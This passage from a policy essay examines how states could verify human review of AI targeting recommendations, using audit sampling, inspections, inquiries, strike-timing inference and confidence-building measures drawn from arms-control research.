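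An audit can miss violations if records are missing. Suppose a command made 1,000 decisions, 50 of which broke the rule, and its staff deleted 45 of those 50 before the audit. Only 5 violations would remain among 955 records, and a sample of 59 would have about a 27 per cent chance of including one. If the staff deleted all 50, no sample would include a violation. Auditors therefore need to compare the log with the air staff's orders before they draw any records.

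Auditors must also recognise the violations they see. They can easily spot a 20-second review in a log, but it is harder to tell that an officer ignored a doubtful photograph. If auditors recognise a share r of the violations they see, p in the formula becomes p × r. If 5 per cent of decisions involve violations and auditors recognise one in four, their chance of finding at least one in 59 records falls from 95 to about 52 per cent. They would need 239 records to bring it back to 95 per cent. If a rule requires officers to exercise "judgement" without defining the term, r may be close to zero. Rules about review times, the age of evidence and the number of approvals are easier to audit.

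A random sample of files may contain no violations even if some occurred elsewhere in the campaign. In the American campaign against Iran, violations in 1 per cent of decisions would have affected about 130 of the 13,000 targets. A random sample of 299 files would have about a 2 per cent chance of including a single mistake like the one in Minab. Auditors should therefore also check every file with a known warning sign, such as evidence that is several years old.

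Other countries have little reason to trust a defence ministry's audit of itself. Participants in the consultations on military AI that Afina summarises thought outside reviewers could add expertise and public legitimacy but worried about confidentiality. Some suggested vetting the reviewers thoroughly or giving the task to a parliamentary body. Independent review consistently ranked low in the voting on safeguards for buying military AI, although Europeans and North Americans were fairly open to it. A parliamentary committee that employs its own cleared auditors would be more credible than the ministry and would not have to show anything to a foreign government.

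### Inquiries, staffing checks and demonstrations

After a wrong strike, investigators can ask for all the information about that strike. Participants in Afina's exercise wanted designated units to retrace the decision and the legal assessment and to check whether someone had interfered with the system. They stressed review and transparency more for decision-support systems than for the electronic warfare systems and drone swarms they also considered.

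An inquiry can find causes that routine records would not reveal, such as staff believing that the software had already checked the age of the evidence. It can also test the army's account against satellite images and witnesses. But an inquiry starts only when somebody notices the mistake, and a missile that destroys an empty warehouse may never prompt one. The state also controls most of the documents. If the command in charge of the Minab strike had submitted a hash of the target file that day, any later change to the file would be detectable, but the Pentagon could still withhold it.

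Inspectors can check staffing with less access to secret material. They can use the roster and the number of approvals that day to calculate the longest average time officers could have spent reviewing each target. If the result is 8 minutes and the rule requires 15, either someone broke the rule or other people did some of the review earlier. Inspectors can also ask officers what happens when they refuse a target, since rosters don't record this.

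*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of AI facilities as feasible now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. Before an announced visit, a command could borrow thirty reviewers from a neighbouring headquarters to appear better staffed than it is. Giving short notice and comparing the roster with the names in the approval log would make this harder.

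A demonstration comes closest to measuring judgement. Observers watch reviewers take a test that uses files for an invented town and contains planted errors. The Dutch armed forces have run related exercises in which personnel compare decisions they made alone with decisions they made with AI. Afina and Mannsperger report in *Benchmark I* that the exercises were meant to change the military's decision-making culture, not to prove anything to outsiders, but a similar exercise could do both.

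An army will want to demonstrate its best team at an easy pace. Observers should therefore pick the reviewers from the duty roster on the morning of the test, use a wartime workload and check that the software is the version in service. Secrecy is a serious problem even when the test files are invented, because a rival who learns which errors reviewers miss also learns how to deceive them. Allies might accept that risk, and rivals could settle for publishing only the share of errors caught. Even a good result would be incomplete evidence, since Human Rights Watch points out that tests and simulations can assess AI systems only partially.

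### What outsiders can infer from strikes

A rival without access can still look for evidence in the fighting. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) suggests looking for weapons that react faster than people can, or for more drones than individual operators could control. Investigators can also examine crashed drones. A drone that seems unable to receive remote commands was probably autonomous, while one without a specialised AI chip probably was not.

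These clues work less well for decision-support. The wreckage of a Tomahawk does not show who recommended the target, and even a high strike rate does not prove that a 15-minute rule was broken. Ten officers working 12 hours a day could have spent 15 minutes on each of the roughly 5,500 targets that American forces struck in the first 12 days of the war against Iran, but the strike totals do not show whether anyone did.

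The time between a target's appearance and the strike is better evidence. If a force's rule requires five minutes of review but it repeatedly hits trucks two minutes after they leave a garage, an observer has good reason to ask for the records. The force may reply that each truck was about to fire, and the observer could check that claim against the records. Inference from outside is therefore most useful for choosing which records to request.

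### Research on verifying AI agreements

A growing field studies how states could check agreements on advanced AI, but most of it deals with a different problem. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, ask how a state could prove that it is not secretly training or running a dangerous model. They reviewed the literature, interviewed 18 experts and identified six largely independent sources of evidence:

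- security features inside AI chips
- devices that tap the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical signs such as power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The study covers the use of thousands of high-end chips for several months. A command that runs a targeting model on a few servers would fall below that threshold. In their example of an agreement on military models, Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow applications. They think chip features and network taps might eventually reveal small deployments of the most advanced models, but both still need substantial research.

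Verification is harder still on a classified network. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data centre's computers and the outside world as raw evidence of what the computers do. In a military headquarters, that traffic could include drone video and the names of targets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military facilities, because inspections there could leak secrets. Targeting software cannot be separated from the military in this way, since its users and data are military.

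Even complete access to the chips could show at most which model ran and when, not whether an officer read a file. A chip that records the software it loads could still prove that the version in service is the one observers tested, which a demonstration alone cannot do. An army could try this on its own network first, with its own auditors checking the results.

Whistleblower programmes and interviews are easier to apply here because they need no new technology. Baker and colleagues say the value of these methods depends on how many people are involved in the violation and how loyal they are. One officer who skips a review can easily hide it, but if a commander orders a hundred reviewers to ignore the minimum review time, any of them could report it. In wartime, though, they may be afraid to talk or may agree with the order.

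### Full verification or confidence-building

Full verification would let a foreign or international inspector confirm what a state reports about its targeting. The history of arms control gives little reason to expect rivals to accept this soon. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examines 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and distinguishes four levels of oversight: independent checks, reports that nobody checks, consultation and no oversight. Nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent checks in the 1990s but none in the 2000s. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

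An agreement can work without inspectors. Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, though neither ban has compliance measures. But those weapons give an army little advantage that it cannot get in other ways, while skipping human review could save minutes when a launcher is about to move. States will want more evidence of compliance when their rivals could gain more by cheating.

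Wan and colleagues think verified agreements require mutual trust when both sides feel highly vulnerable. Argüello (2026) puts less weight on trust, arguing that nuclear cooperation has often rested on converging interests, and that procedures and verification then reduced uncertainty. If Argüello is right, the United States and China would need a shared fear, such as a mistaken strike between their navies, and a form of verification whose drawbacks are smaller than the harm it prevents, but they would not need to trust each other first.

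The main drawback of verification is that it could expose secrets. A target file can reveal an informant, a satellite's capabilities or a gap in coverage, and some of this stays sensitive for years, well beyond Altmann's delay of several months. States will also protect their software. At the September talks on autonomous weapons, Türkiye said for the record that nothing in the text required it to share source code or training data, according to a machine-made United Nations transcript. The hash scheme would require neither, so it is one of the few forms of verification that such a state might consider.

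Confidence-building measures would require less. Altmann suggests that states could use secure records in this way before any treaty exists, with a trusted intermediary holding the codes and confirming a recording when asked. After a disputed strike, the attacker could show the other government one file and prove that nobody had rewritten it. This would mainly help honest states defend themselves, because the attacker would choose which files to show and a dishonest state could withhold incriminating ones.

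**Incident databases.** Ermert reports that some participants at the 2026 REAIM summit hoped for agreement on a shared database of military AI incidents. An entry could describe the type of system, the error and the check that missed it, without giving the location of the strike. NATO allies that use Maven have an interest in such a database because a fault that one finds may affect them all.

A database of reported errors could not show which army is most careful. A state that reports 20 errors may have worse software than one that reports two, or it may search for errors more thoroughly. Comparing them would require knowing how many recommendations each army reviewed, which most would refuse to publish. Participants should therefore use the entries to find faults, and should agree not to treat a report as an admission of legal guilt, because otherwise few would submit any. Victims and courts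 would still need a separate inquiry.

**Legal reviews.** States could also exchange the methods they use to review new weapons under Article 36, without disclosing the results. Boulanin argues in *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* that the expense of testing gives states a strong reason to cooperate. A small army could copy a larger one's test of whether software mistakes vans for launchers. But exchanging methods would not show how a headquarters works in wartime, and many states may not review decision-support software at all because they do not consider it a weapon.

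Some exchanges already exist. Afina and Mannsperger report that defence ministers in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations agreed in February 2025 to share information and good practice on military AI. UNIDIR (2026) describes a discussion of confidence-building measures with Tsinghua University, which runs an unofficial US-China dialogue on AI and security with the Brookings Institution. *Trust by Design?* (2025) calls on the US and Chinese governments to go further and adopt joint verification and incident notification.

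For now, confidence-building between rivals and real audits at home are a better choice than joint inspection of targeting cells. Joint inspection would probably fail because of secrecy, and a dispute about access could derail an otherwise useful agreement on reporting mistakes. Even with confidence-building and audits, a government determined to deceive its rival could still do so, so states should not rely on these measures for limits that could decide a war if secretly broken.

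*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recommends building an incomplete verification system early, with the authority and precedents to close its gaps quickly once governments want to. Armed forces could start by keeping chained logs and letting cleared auditors compare them with strike orders. They could publish how many files the auditors sampled and how many broke the rule. Allies could then test the glass boxes in exercises with invented targets, where a leak would do little harm and teams could try to cheat.
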